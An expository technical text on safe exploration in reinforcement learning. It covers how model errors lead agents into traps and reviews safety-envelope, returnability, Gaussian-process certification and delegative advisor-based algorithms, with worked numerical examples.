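Reward errors do much less harm than transition errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that without normalization the transition term grows with the square of the horizon, and that reward errors are not severe by comparison. In normalized terms, a reward error of 0.001 at every step causes a loss of at most 0.001 however long the horizon, while a transition error of the same size can lose nearly all the value. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the gap between simulated and real value into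 response error, where the simulator gives the wrong reward in a given state, and state displacement, where the simulator reaches states that the real system has not. The machine has no response error, because a real working machine also gives a reward of 1. The gap comes from state displacement, since after 1,000 presses the simulated machine is certainly working and the real one is working with probability 37%.

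### Some probabilities matter far more than others

The lemma treats all errors of 0.001 in a transition probability alike, though most are harmless. For example, a working machine might be either warm, when it pays 1, or cold, when it pays 0.9, and switch between the two with probability 0.5 at each step. If the chance of going cold is really 0.501, the average reward falls by about 0.00005. An error of the same size in the chance of breaking lowers the average reward by 0.91 over a horizon of 10,000 steps, roughly 18,000 times as much.

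*Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) studies how unevenly errors in individual transition probabilities affect Markov chains, which move between states without an agent choosing actions. The usual bounds on how far a chain's long-run distribution can shift multiply the size of the error by one "condition number" for the whole chain. The paper proves that no bound of this kind can capture wide differences in sensitivity between individual probabilities, and it computes a separate sensitivity for each. In an example from statistical physics, the condition numbers in all eight bounds the paper compares grow exponentially as the temperature falls, while many of the individual sensitivities stay bounded. Someone who knew the sensitivities could collect most of their data on the few probabilities that most affect the long-run distribution.

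A small model error can greatly change how often a chain visits a state if the chain takes a long time to return to that state. *Markov chain sensitivity measured by mean first passage times* (2001) shows that the relative change is at most half the size of the error multiplied by the longest average time to reach the state from another. Suppose a mechanic mends the machine with probability 0.01 at each step, so that a repair takes 100 steps on average. If the model has *p* = 0.0001 and the true value is 0.001, half the size of the error is 0.0009 and the bound is 0.0009 × 100, or 9%. The machine works 99% of the time in the model and 91% of the time in reality, a relative change of about 8%. If a repair takes 10,000 steps on average, those shares are 50% and 9%, and the bound is 900%, which is too large to be useful. A trap is the extreme case in which the chain never returns and the condition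 number is infinite.

The agent can also be wrong about repairs. Suppose it knows that run breaks the machine one time in a thousand, but its model includes the mechanic, who in reality never comes. At a horizon of 10,000, run is worth 0.91 in the model, above green's 0.8, but its true value is 0.09. The model's only error is about what happens after the machine breaks, and that error is only one in a hundred.

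### Why more data does not cheaply repair the model

The obvious way to correct a model that is slightly wrong about *p* is to press run more often and count the breakages. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on *p*. If each press has probability *p* of causing a breakage, the chance of *n* harmless presses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* harmless presses, *p* is at most 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

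To certify that *p* is at most 0.0001, the agent needs about 30,000 harmless presses. But this test carries the risk it is meant to measure, because if *p* is exactly 0.0001, 30,000 presses break the machine with probability 95%.

Engineers with many replaceable machines can estimate *p*, the probability that a press breaks the machine, by testing. At *p* = 0.0001, 30,000 presses spread across the machines break about three of them on average. An agent with only one machine can't do this. As long as its machine still works, the observed frequency of breakage is exactly zero, whatever *p* is. An agent that uses this frequency as its estimate will therefore have a model with *p* = 0 for as long as the model is useful. Avrachenkov and colleagues, in their survey, let the estimation error vanish as observations accumulate. That is reasonable for most statistical procedures, but here the observations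 stop at the first breakage.

Careful reasoning from harmless presses helps only slowly. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.0001. Each harmless press is weak evidence because the two hypotheses predict almost the same thing every time. After 1,000 harmless presses, Bayes's rule lowers the weight on the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 47.5%. After 30,000, it is still nearly 5%. The flickering warning light, by contrast, took the agent from 50% to 94% in two observations.

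An agent with no particular expectations about *p* does no better. If it starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *n* harmless presses it should estimate only about an even chance of surviving another *n*.

The amount of testing needed also grows with the agent's horizon *H*. Run is the better button only if *p* is below about 0.25/*H*, and by the rule of three, it takes 12*H* harmless presses to establish that. For a horizon of 10,000, that is 120,000 presses, so the testing lasts twelve times as long as the period the agent cares about.

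The agent could learn from someone else's records instead. Suppose an operator has run the machine for a million steps, mostly with the green button, and has pressed run only 1,000 times. If *p* = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that no breakage occurred. A model fitted to these records with *p* = 0 misplaces an average of one millionth of the probability per recorded step, so it looks very accurate. But the planner then presses run at every step, which makes the average error a thousand times larger. A cautious operator's long record without breakages is therefore little evidence of what will happen to an agent that presses run often. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for this situation, with one term for the model's error on the data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected them.

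### A wrong probability, a missing trap and a mistaken state

So far, the agent's model has been sound except for one wrong number. Harmless trials slowly move its beliefs in the right direction, and it can allow for the remaining doubt by considering a range of values for *p* or planning for the worst value in that range. Other kinds of error about a trap are worse.

The trap may be missing from every hypothesis the agent considers. Suppose the machine needs oil, and without it the 5,000th press of run will certainly break it. The agent doesn't know about oil and considers only two hypotheses, *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.001, which it weights equally at first. Each harmless press makes it more confident that *p* = 0, so its confidence is highest, at 99.3%, just before the 5,000th press breaks the machine.

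Adding more values of *p* to the list would not have helped, since every hypothesis of that form treats the presses as independent. The simulation lemma would not have revealed the danger either. The model's predictions are perfect at every state the agent has visited and completely wrong at one state it has not, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless even at a horizon of 100. A much larger class, such as all computable environments, does contain the hypothesis about oil. It also contains hypotheses in which the machine fails at the 6,000th press, or the 60,000th, or only if the agent stops to oil it. The agent cannot learn from harmless presses which of the remaining hypotheses to believe, so a richer class leads back to the problem of the two unlabeled buttons.

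In the remaining case, the agent's hypotheses are fine but it is mistaken about which state it is in. Suppose the machine overheats at random on one step in a thousand. Pressing run always breaks the machine if it is hot and is harmless if it is cool. The agent knows all of this but has no thermometer, so it can't tell hot from cool. If it assumes the machine is always cool, its effective *p* is again 0.001 and its value at a horizon of 10,000 is 0.09. If it knows that it can't tell, it should choose green, which has a value of 0.8.

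With a thermometer, the agent can press green on the hot steps, run on all the others, and earn 0.9998. A thermometer that misses one hot step in a hundred still lowers the effective *p* to 0.00001 and raises the value to about 0.91. Better estimates of how often the machine overheats would never get the agent above 0.8, so here improving the sensors helps more than refining the probabilities.

Mistaken states also undermine the rule of three, which assumes that the trials and the later presses carry the same risk. If the machine overheats only in the afternoon, 30,000 harmless presses in the morning do not bound the risk in the afternoon, and an agent whose state does not include the time of day cannot detect the difference.

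An agent may be wrong in any of these ways about its advisor as well as its environment. For example, the advisor may be about to make a mistake that none of the agent's hypotheses include.

### Why the planner picks the action whose danger the model understates

An agent that maximizes value tends to choose actions that its model rates too favorably. It can therefore run into the model's fatal errors more often than chance would suggest, even if the errors are scattered at random.

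Lobel and Parr bound the loss from planning in a wrong model by comparing the policy that is really best with the one that is best in the model. The loss is the sum of three differences:

1. the real value of the best policy minus its value in the model;
2. its value in the model minus the model's value for the chosen policy;
3. the model's value for the chosen policy minus that policy's real value.

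The second difference is never positive, because the agent chose the policy with the highest value in the model. The loss is therefore at most twice the model's largest error in the value of any policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* uses the same argument.

For the machine at γ = 0.9999 and *p* = 0.001, the differences are 0, −0.2 and 0.91, which add up to a loss of 0.71. The model is exactly right about green, so the loss comes entirely from the third difference, the overestimate of the policy that the agent follows. The model could be wrong about many other policies without causing any loss, provided that they still looked worse than a policy it was right about.

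Selection makes such overestimates likely even when the individual estimates are good. Suppose a machine has 100 buttons. Ten are harmless and give a reward of 0.9, while the other ninety give 1 but break the machine one time in a thousand. Engineers test each button 5,000 times on replaceable machines, and a planner with a horizon of 10,000 uses the observed frequency of breakage as its estimate of *p*. These estimates are unbiased, because the observed frequencies for the dangerous buttons on average equal the true value of 0.001.

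Each dangerous button has only a 0.7% chance of getting through its 5,000 tests without a recorded breakage, but there are ninety of them, and the chance that at least one does is about 45%. If one does, the planner gives it a value of 1, prefers it to the harmless buttons at 0.9, and ends up with 0.09. The planner never picks a dangerous button with even one recorded breakage, because such a button's estimated value is at most about 0.33, so the only dangerous buttons it can pick are those whose tests were misleading. With 900 dangerous buttons and the same number of tests for each, the chance that at least one gets through is above 99%. An agent with more options, or one that searches through them more thoroughly, needs a more accurate model to be equally safe.

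A Bayesian agent can correct for this by considering how common harmless buttons are among those that pay 1. If half of them are harmless, a clean record of 5,000 tests leaves a 0.7% chance that the button is dangerous, and pressing it is sensible. If only one in a thousand is harmless, the same record leaves an 87% chance that the button is dangerous, and the agent should take the 0.9. The correction works if the agent's prior is about right, but the agent can't learn from the tests whether it is.

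## Exploring outward from actions known to be safe

An agent that cannot trust its estimates of which actions are dangerous can start from a few actions known to be harmless and use their results to work out which others are safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares this to how people learn to fly model helicopters. A novice lifts the helicopter just off the ground, puts it down again, and practises steering while it is still low enough to land safely with the motor off. This method needs no advisor, but somebody has to supply the first safe actions and a reason to expect that their results will help predict the effects of the next ones.

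### Kosoy's expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's version starts from a finite list of hypotheses, each of them an MDP. The designer attaches to each hypothesis a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true, in the earlier sense that they keep the highest attainable long-run value within reach. The list may leave out some safe actions, but for every state it must include at least one Blackwell optimal action. The agent then proceeds as follows:

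1. In each state, it chooses at random among the actions that are on the lists of all its remaining hypotheses.
2. It continues until it has settled into a group of states that it keeps revisiting, and has learned how its actions work there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that disagree with what it has learned. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be on all the remaining lists.
4. It starts again with the larger set of actions, and stops when a round adds nothing new.

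Suppose the machine with the worn-off labels, whose lamp glows the color of the fatal button, also has a boost lever. The safe colored button gives a reward of 0.8, while the lever gives a reward of 1 but may break the machine. A gauge shows whether the lever is dangerous, but only while the machine is running. The agent has four hypotheses, because either colored button may be the fatal one and the lever may or may not be fatal.

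At first, only rest and the lamp are on all four lists. The lamp glows red, which eliminates two hypotheses, and blue is on both remaining lists. The agent presses blue and reads the gauge, which eliminates one more hypothesis. If the gauge shows that boost is harmless, boost is on the only list left, and the agent has found the optimal policy without taking an action that was unsafe under any hypothesis it still held at the time.

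The process can also stop early. Without the gauge, the agent never learns whether boost is safe and earns 0.8 forever, even if it could have earned 1. Without the lamp, it can only rest, so it survives and earns nothing. If the machine has no rest button either, no action is on all the lists and the procedure fails at the first step.

Kosoy argues that a designer can find out in advance, in polynomial time, which of these will happen. Under any one hypothesis, an agent acting at random in the first round ends up in one of the recurrent classes, which don't overlap, so there are at most as many classes as states. In later rounds the possible groups of states could overlap, but an agent that reaches one state of an earlier group can be treated as having the whole group. This adds no new final outcomes and removes only outcomes better than those that remain, so the worst case stays the same.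 A computer therefore has to track only a short list of groups for each hypothesis.

This check is easier than deciding whether a set of environments is learnable at all, which is NP-hard, but the envelope misses some solutions. In the earlier example with a row of switches, suppose that under one hypothesis the last chance to start the machine is to set switch 9 up, and under another it is to set switch 9 down. No setting of switch 9 is on both lists, so the procedure fails there, even if some choice of the earlier switches would have started the machine under both hypotheses.

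Requiring an action to be on every list is also very strict. A single remaining hypothesis under which the lamp breaks the machine rules out the lamp, however improbable the hypothesis. A class as rich as all computable environments contains such a hypothesis for every action, so the agent could never start. In 2023 Kosoy called this kind of case a significant limitation, because an agent with a rich prior can discover new safe actions at best approximately.

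In practice the agent would have to ignore some improbable hypotheses. If these have a total probability of 0.001, the agent estimates its risk of ruin as at most 0.1% per round, and at most about 1% over ten rounds. This estimate is reliable only if the prior is. Kosoy tentatively proposes a guarantee that begins once the agent's posterior is close to a distribution that the procedure can handle. She doubts that anyone can tractably guarantee optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks.

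Several other parts are conjecture. Kosoy leaves open what regret bounds hold when the procedure succeeds. When it fails, she wants to find the set of hypotheses with the largest total weight for which it would succeed. She speculates that this problem is related to the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim that certain optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. If so, there may be an efficient way to find a set with nearly the largest weight, but not the largest. She also hopes to apply the method to states that take a very long time to leave, such as a machine being broken until somebody repairs it after 1,000 steps. The bounds for communicating MDPs depend on the worst possible mistake, and an agent that avoided such mistakes might do much better than those bounds indicate.

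### Keeping the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs, but it doesn't need a list of safe actions. It may follow an exploration policy only if, whenever someone recalls it, it could get home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98. A crashed helicopter can't get home, so this rule limits the risk of crashing.

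Once a designer accepts some risk, lists of safe actions no longer work, because safety then depends on the whole policy. If an action destroys the agent one time in a thousand and the required chance of return is 0.8, the agent can take the action about 220 times but not 1,000 times. Kosoy's lists avoid this problem by excluding any action with a risk of permanent harm, however small.

The agent must also have a single plan for getting back. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way home is equally likely to run through either of two states, and the agent doesn't know which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has no return plan it can rely on.

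Planning with the average of the possible environments is another mistake. Suppose the only way home crosses a square that is either always passable, with probability 0.8, or never passable, and the agent can find out only by trying. Its true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home.

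Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It keeps the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain. In the example, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total is 0.4. This lowers the estimated chance of return from 0.8 to 0.6. Doubling the estimated risk in this way is safe, but it rules out some acceptable trips.

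One test of this method simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. The test measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
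| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Another rover was required to be able to return with probability 0.98, but it calculated this probability from the averaged model and did equally badly. When the required probability was 1, safe exploration was impossible.

The guarantee holds only if the belief is right, since the 0.98 is a probability under that belief. The belief must also connect places the agent has seen with places it hasn't, or the agent can learn about a slope only by driving onto it. Requiring that the agent be able to return can also be too strict. A one-way route to a much better plain is not a trap, because a rover loses no long-run value by staying there, but the rule forbids the trip unless the risk allowance covers it.

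### Judging a place by its neighbors

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines returnability with an explicit rule for getting from one safe state to the next. The agent must stay in states whose safety value is above a threshold *h*, but it can measure that value only with noise. It knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, models the safety value with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is smaller near states the agent has measured.

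From these the algorithm computes a lower bound *l*(*s*) on the safety value of each state. It also uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance *d*. It certifies a new state *s′* if, for some state *s* that it has already certified,

$$l(s) - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

The agent may enter a new state only if it can get there in one step from the certified set and can return through certified states alone. Among the states that might let it certify more states, it visits the one whose safety value is most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that after finitely many measurements it has certified every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

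The proof needs a starting set of safe states, known deterministic transitions, a correct *L* and a bound *B* on the norm of the safety function. The norm measures how irregular the function is relative to the kernel, the formula that sets how strongly the Gaussian process relates nearby values. *B* helps determine how many standard deviations wide the confidence interval must be, and the formula for that width is very conservative. Even if *B* were zero and the first measurement carried only one unit of information, allowing a 1% chance of failure would require an interval of about 170 standard deviations on either side.

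Turchetta and colleagues' Mars simulation therefore departs from the theorem by replacing the formula with a small constant and not using *L* to certify states. They also had to tune the Gaussian process so that the rover would stay safe and still explore a reasonable amount. With these choices, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable part of a 120 by 70 meter area without an unsafe move. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and one without the safety threshold eventually tried to cross the edge of a crater.

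### A constant that is slightly too small

Suppose a rover moves along a row of cells. The safety value must stay above 0, and the designer assumes that it changes by at most 0.4 per cell. The rover measures without noise and reads 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45 in the first four cells. The largest change so far is 0.2, half the assumed limit, so the assumption looks cautious. Under that assumption, the fifth cell must have a value of at least 0.05, so the rover drives in. But the value actually drops by 0.5 between the fourth and fifth cells, so the fifth cell has a value of −0.05 and is a trap.

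With the correct constant, the bound for the fifth cell would have been −0.05 and the rover would have stayed where it was. A very large constant is not a good solution either. With a constant of 1, the rover cannot certify any other cell as safe from its first reading of 0.95, so it never leaves the first cell even though the next three are safe.

The error of 0.1 matters only when the rover's reading is between 0.4 and 0.5. Below 0.4 the rover doesn't advance, and above 0.5 the correct constant would also have certified the next cell. Most certified moves therefore succeed despite the error. But an algorithm that tries to enlarge the safe set keeps returning to its edge, where such readings occur. If one newly certified cell in a hundred has such a drop, a rover that enters 300 of them has a 5% chance of surviving.

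A safety margin would help. If the rover had required a bound of at least 0.1 instead of 0, it would not have entered the fifth cell, and in general a margin of 0.1 covers an error of 0.1 per cell. Turchetta and colleagues used a margin in their simulation, setting the threshold at 25 degrees for a rover that could climb 30. But the size of the margin is another number that somebody has to guess. Plaut and colleagues make a similar assumption about neighboring states, called local generalization, but let the agent ask an advisor when it is far from familiar states.

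The rover can't safely measure the constant first. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the measurements needed to estimate it must themselves be safe. Measurements from the safe side may also be unrepresentative, because Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect the least smooth behavior in the unsafe areas. Their example is a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. At 0.9999 the distance shrinks toward zero, and at 1.0001 it grows without limit, so a tiny change in the factor produces a huge change in the outcome.

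### What happens when designers guess the constants

Most of the evidence comes from safe Bayesian optimization, in which an algorithm tries settings, such as the parameters of a robot's controller, and must never try an unsafe one. SafeOpt, the standard algorithm, certifies settings by the same rule as SafeMDP but doesn't have to travel between states. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical confidence intervals with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations.

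They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. The two-standard-deviation interval failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so good results on one problem are weak evidence about another. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, giving it a valid Lipschitz constant so that any failures would come from the confidence intervals.

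| Confidence interval | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Formula with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

The formula was supposed to allow failures in at most 1% of runs, but 13% failed when the norm was set to a quarter of its true value. As in the row of cells, a large overestimate keeps the algorithm from exploring. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) also argue that engineers have no practical way to derive a bound on the norm from what they know about a system, so they can't tell which guesses are cautious. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while the algorithms depend on this bound.

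Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings as safe using only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. If both are right, it never tries an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process only determines which certified setting to try next, so engineers can tune it without affecting safety. A Lipschitz constant is easier to judge than a norm because it is a maximum rate of change, which an engineer may be able to derive from physics or a good simulation. However, LoSBO with a constant of 0.4 would still have sent the rover into the fifth cell. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, although it did well in their experiments.

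Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it from the data. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), already did this, and the 2025 paper adds a proof that the resulting exploration is safe. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as its bound on the true function's norm. As measurements accumulate, the random functions come to resemble the true one and the bound tightens.

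On a test function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1, and failed to find the best setting in the available time when the assumed norm was 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. It also stayed safe in six simulated control tasks and while tuning the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials.

The guarantee may be weaker than it sounds for a system that can't recover from a single mistake. With the paper's parameters, the proof allows the algorithm to try an unsafe setting in about 11% of runs, though the estimated norm was too low only twice in tests on 200 random functions. The proof also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the true function. Their 200 test functions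 came from a similar random construction, so the tests provide little evidence about other kinds of functions. If a real system has a sudden drop just beyond the settings the algorithm has tried, the measurements won't reveal it, and the estimated norm may be too low.

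## Delegating uncertain actions to an advisor

Exploring outward from safe actions works only if someone first writes down a set of them and a constant or prior that relates them to the other actions. A person who can't write this knowledge down may still be able to act on it while the agent watches. Kosoy argues that people already know how to avoid the traps in any task they can do, and that the hard part is transferring this knowledge to the algorithm. Because much of it is intuitive, she prefers to keep a human in the loop.

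In her scheme, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, delegating, which lets an advisor pick an ordinary action for it. The advisor's action affects the environment just as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and the new state. If the advisor never enters a trap, delegating is always harmless, and it serves the same purpose as the lamp that glowed the color of the fatal button. The agent still has to learn to act alone, because an advisor who avoids traps may earn very little reward.

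### An advisor who favors the best action

Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), gives the agent less information. The advisor knows the environment and the rewards, but the agent never sees a reward. The agent has to infer from the advisor's choices which actions are dangerous and which are worth taking, so those choices must reflect how good the actions are. Let ℓ(*a*) = *V* − *Q*(*a*) be the normalized value lost by taking action *a*. The advisor may take *a* at most e^(−βℓ(*a*)) times as often as its most frequent action, where β measures the advisor's rationality. Its most frequent action must therefore be optimal.

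In the machine with the run, rest and force buttons, with a horizon of 10,000 and β = 1,000, force gives up nearly all the value, so the advisor presses it at most e^(−1000) times as often as run, which is effectively never. But rest gives up only 0.0001, so the advisor may press it 0.905 times as often as run. An advisor that rests this often runs the machine on 52.5% of steps and earns an average reward of about 0.525, as would an agent that always delegated. If the agent instead delegates 2,000 times and then keeps pressing the button the advisor pressed most, it has about a 99% chance of having picked run.

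The theorem requires β to grow faster than *t*^(2/3), where *t* is the horizon, and a commenter on the post worked out where the exponent comes from. The agent acts alone when it expects this to lose less than 1/(β*t*^(1/*x*)), and otherwise delegates. Over about *t* steps, it loses at most about *t*^(1−1/*x*)/β by acting alone. It delegates about *t*^(2/*x*) times and loses about 1/β each time, because the advisor sometimes picks a poor action. The two total losses are equal when *x* = 3. Each is then *t*^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than *t*^(2/3).

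Another commenter objected that this advisor still has a positive chance of entering the trap, so regret would grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that this holds for a fixed advisor and a fixed agent, but here both become more careful as the horizon grows. If the probability of ruin *p*(*t*) goes to zero, the expected loss *p*(*t*) × *t* grows more slowly than *t*. The theorem therefore covers an advisor who takes more care when more is at stake, but not one with a constant error rate.

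*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers an advisor who has beliefs about the environment but doesn't know it for certain. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent's expected result approaches the best that someone with those beliefs could achieve. The agent can't do better than that on dangers nobody can test.

### A merely sane advisor

Later in 2017 Kosoy let the agent see its own rewards. It can then compare safe actions for itself, so the advisor mainly has to reveal which actions are safe. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, asks only that the advisor avoid traps and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal action. The 2019 paper makes the second requirement slightly stricter. Write υ(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the advisor takes action *a* in state *s*. For a number ε between 0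 and 1, the advisor is ε-sane if in every state *s*

$$\{a:\upsilon(a\mid s)>0\}\subseteq\mathcal{A}^{0}(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \upsilon(a^{\star}\mid s)>\epsilon\ \text{ for some } a^{\star}\in\mathcal{A}^{\star}(s)$$

Here 𝒜⁰(*s*) is the set of safe actions in *s*, and 𝒜⋆(*s*) is the set of Blackwell optimal ones.

An advisor who presses run once in a hundred steps and otherwise rests is 0.005-sane, although it earns only 0.01. An advisor who always rests isn't sane for any ε, and neither is one who presses force once in a million steps. The first condition allows no exceptions, so the theorem gives no guarantee if the advisor makes even rare fatal mistakes. For the same reason, a sane advisor never presses the run button that breaks the machine one time in a thousand, even at horizons short enough to make it worth pressing.

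The weaker assumption about the advisor also weakens the guarantee. The bound on normalized regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) here, compared with (1 − γ)^(1/3) in the inverse version. At a horizon of a trillion steps, ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.001 and 0.0001.

### The algorithm step by step

The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each of which pairs a candidate environment with a candidate advisor who is ε-sane in it. For each hypothesis the designer computes a policy in advance. In every state, this policy takes a Blackwell optimal action that the hypothetical advisor takes with probability greater than ε. The designer also chooses an interval length *T* and a threshold η. The agent then proceeds as follows:

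1. It gives every hypothesis a weight of 1/*N*.
2. At the start of each interval of *T* steps, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights.
3. On each step, it looks up the action that the drawn hypothesis's policy takes in the current state.
4. If there is any remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
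5. If the drawn hypothesis has been eliminated during the interval, the agent takes any action that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses. If there is no such action, it delegates.
6. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule. After acting alone, its evidence is the new state. After delegating, its evidence also includes the advisor's choice.
7. It sets any weight below η to zero, rescales the rest and goes on to the next step.

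Steps 2 and 3 are Thompson sampling, which by itself would lead the agent into every trap. Step 4 prevents this. As long as the true hypothesis has some weight, the agent acts alone only when the real advisor might have taken the same action, and a sane advisor takes only safe actions. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take that action in that state, because the hypotheses link one state to another. Kosoy points out that if this were required, the regret bound would grow with the number of states instead of the number of hypotheses.

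Step 7 lets the agent take calculated risks, but its threshold can also eliminate the true hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion implies that the advisor never presses run. Without the threshold, the agent would have to delegate every time it wanted to press run, until the evidence eliminated that hypothesis completely. The same problem stopped the expanding safety envelope from working with a rich list of hypotheses.

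### Two machines with the fatal buttons swapped

On the earlier machine with only a red and a blue button, red is the safe button under the first hypothesis and blue is the safe one under the second.

The agent gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. If it draws the first, it considers pressing red. Under the second hypothesis the advisor would never press red, so the agent delegates. A sane advisor has only one safe button to press. If it presses red, the weight of the second hypothesis drops to zero, and the agent then presses red by itself forever. Its regret is zero, since even the delegated step earned the full reward. Without an advisor, every algorithm had a regret of at least 0.495 on one of these two machines at a horizon of 100.

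Now suppose there is also a rest button, and the advisor rests on 90% of steps and presses the safe colored button on the other 10%. Resting is equally likely under both hypotheses, so seeing the advisor rest leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent delegates again. On average, the agent delegates ten times, and the advisor rests on nine of them. The resulting loss is about 0.0009 at a horizon of 10,000. If the agent had drawn the wrong hypothesis at the start of the interval, it may also rest until the next draw, since step 5 accepts any action that is possible under the remaining hypothesis.

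The danger of step 7 appears once the machine has its warning light back, which gives the right signal on 80% of steps. The light gives the agent evidence even when the advisor isn't acting. Suppose η = 0.1. If misleading signals outnumber truthful ones by two, the weight on the true hypothesis falls to 1/17, or about 0.06, and the agent discards it. About 4.4% of the time, the agent does this before the advisor or the light settles the matter correctly. All the weight is then on the wrong hypothesis, under which the advisor might well press the fatal button, so the agent presses it without delegating.

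With η = 0.01, the agent discards the truth only if misleading signals outnumber truthful ones by four, and the chance of this falls to 0.2%. But the agent would also keep consulting the advisor about less probable dangers.

### Why the delegations run out

The proof uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true, to limit how often the agent delegates. Entropy is ln *N* when *N* hypotheses have equal weight and zero when one has all the weight. Observations reduce it on average, and it can't fall below zero, so the agent can gain at most ln *N* of information in total. If every delegation yields at least a fixed amount of information on average, the agent can't delegate forever.

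In the example with the rest button, the total is ln 2, or 0.69. Each delegation resolves all the uncertainty with probability 0.1 and otherwise reveals nothing, so it yields 0.069 on average. Dividing 0.69 by 0.069 gives the ten delegations that the agent needs.

The general case needs a lower bound on the information gained from any delegation. Under step 4, the agent delegates only if the advisor takes the action in question with probability greater than ε under the drawn hypothesis and never takes it under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a weight of at least η, since step 7 removes any with less, so seeing whether the advisor takes the action is always informative. Under step 5, the agent delegates only if every action is impossible under some remaining hypothesis, so whatever the advisor does eliminates at least one of them. Kosoy proves that in both cases the information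 gained is at least of order ηε, which limits the expected number of delegations to order ln *N*/(ηε).

For the machine with the rest button, with η and ε both 0.1, the exact version of this limit is about 180 delegations, while the agent needs ten. The limit is loose because it allows for a hypothesis whose weight is only just above the threshold, and the agent learns little from eliminating one it already mostly disbelieved.

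A similar argument limits how long the agent can keep choosing safe but inferior actions. If a wrong hypothesis makes it follow a worse policy, its average reward will differ from what it would be if that hypothesis were true. Let *d* be the expected gap in reward per step between drawing the true hypothesis and drawing one according to the current weights. Then each interval yields at least 2η*d*² of information. With two hypotheses and η = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 yields at least 0.008 per interval, so it can last at most 87 intervals.

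These arguments work only while the true hypothesis keeps some weight. Kosoy first analyzes an imaginary agent that is told which hypothesis is true whenever that hypothesis's weight falls below η. This agent never takes an unsafe action. She then bounds the chance that the real agent's history differs from the imaginary one's. The weights are correct posterior probabilities, so each time the agent drops hypotheses, the chance that the true one is among them is at most η. This happens at most *N* − 1 times, so the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1). In the example with the warning light, this limit is 10% for η = 0.1, and the actual figure was 4.4%.

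### The regret bound

Put together, these pieces give a bound on normalized regret, averaged over the *N* hypotheses. With *H* for the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and *A* for the number of actions, it is

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\tau}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{\eta H}}+\frac{T\ln N}{\eta^{2}H}\left(A+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)\right)$$

*C* is a constant that the paper doesn't calculate.

The first term, η*N*, accounts for the possibility that the agent discards the true hypothesis. Such an agent may enter a trap, so the bound counts all of its value as lost. The other terms don't involve traps, because an agent that still gives the true hypothesis some weight never enters one.

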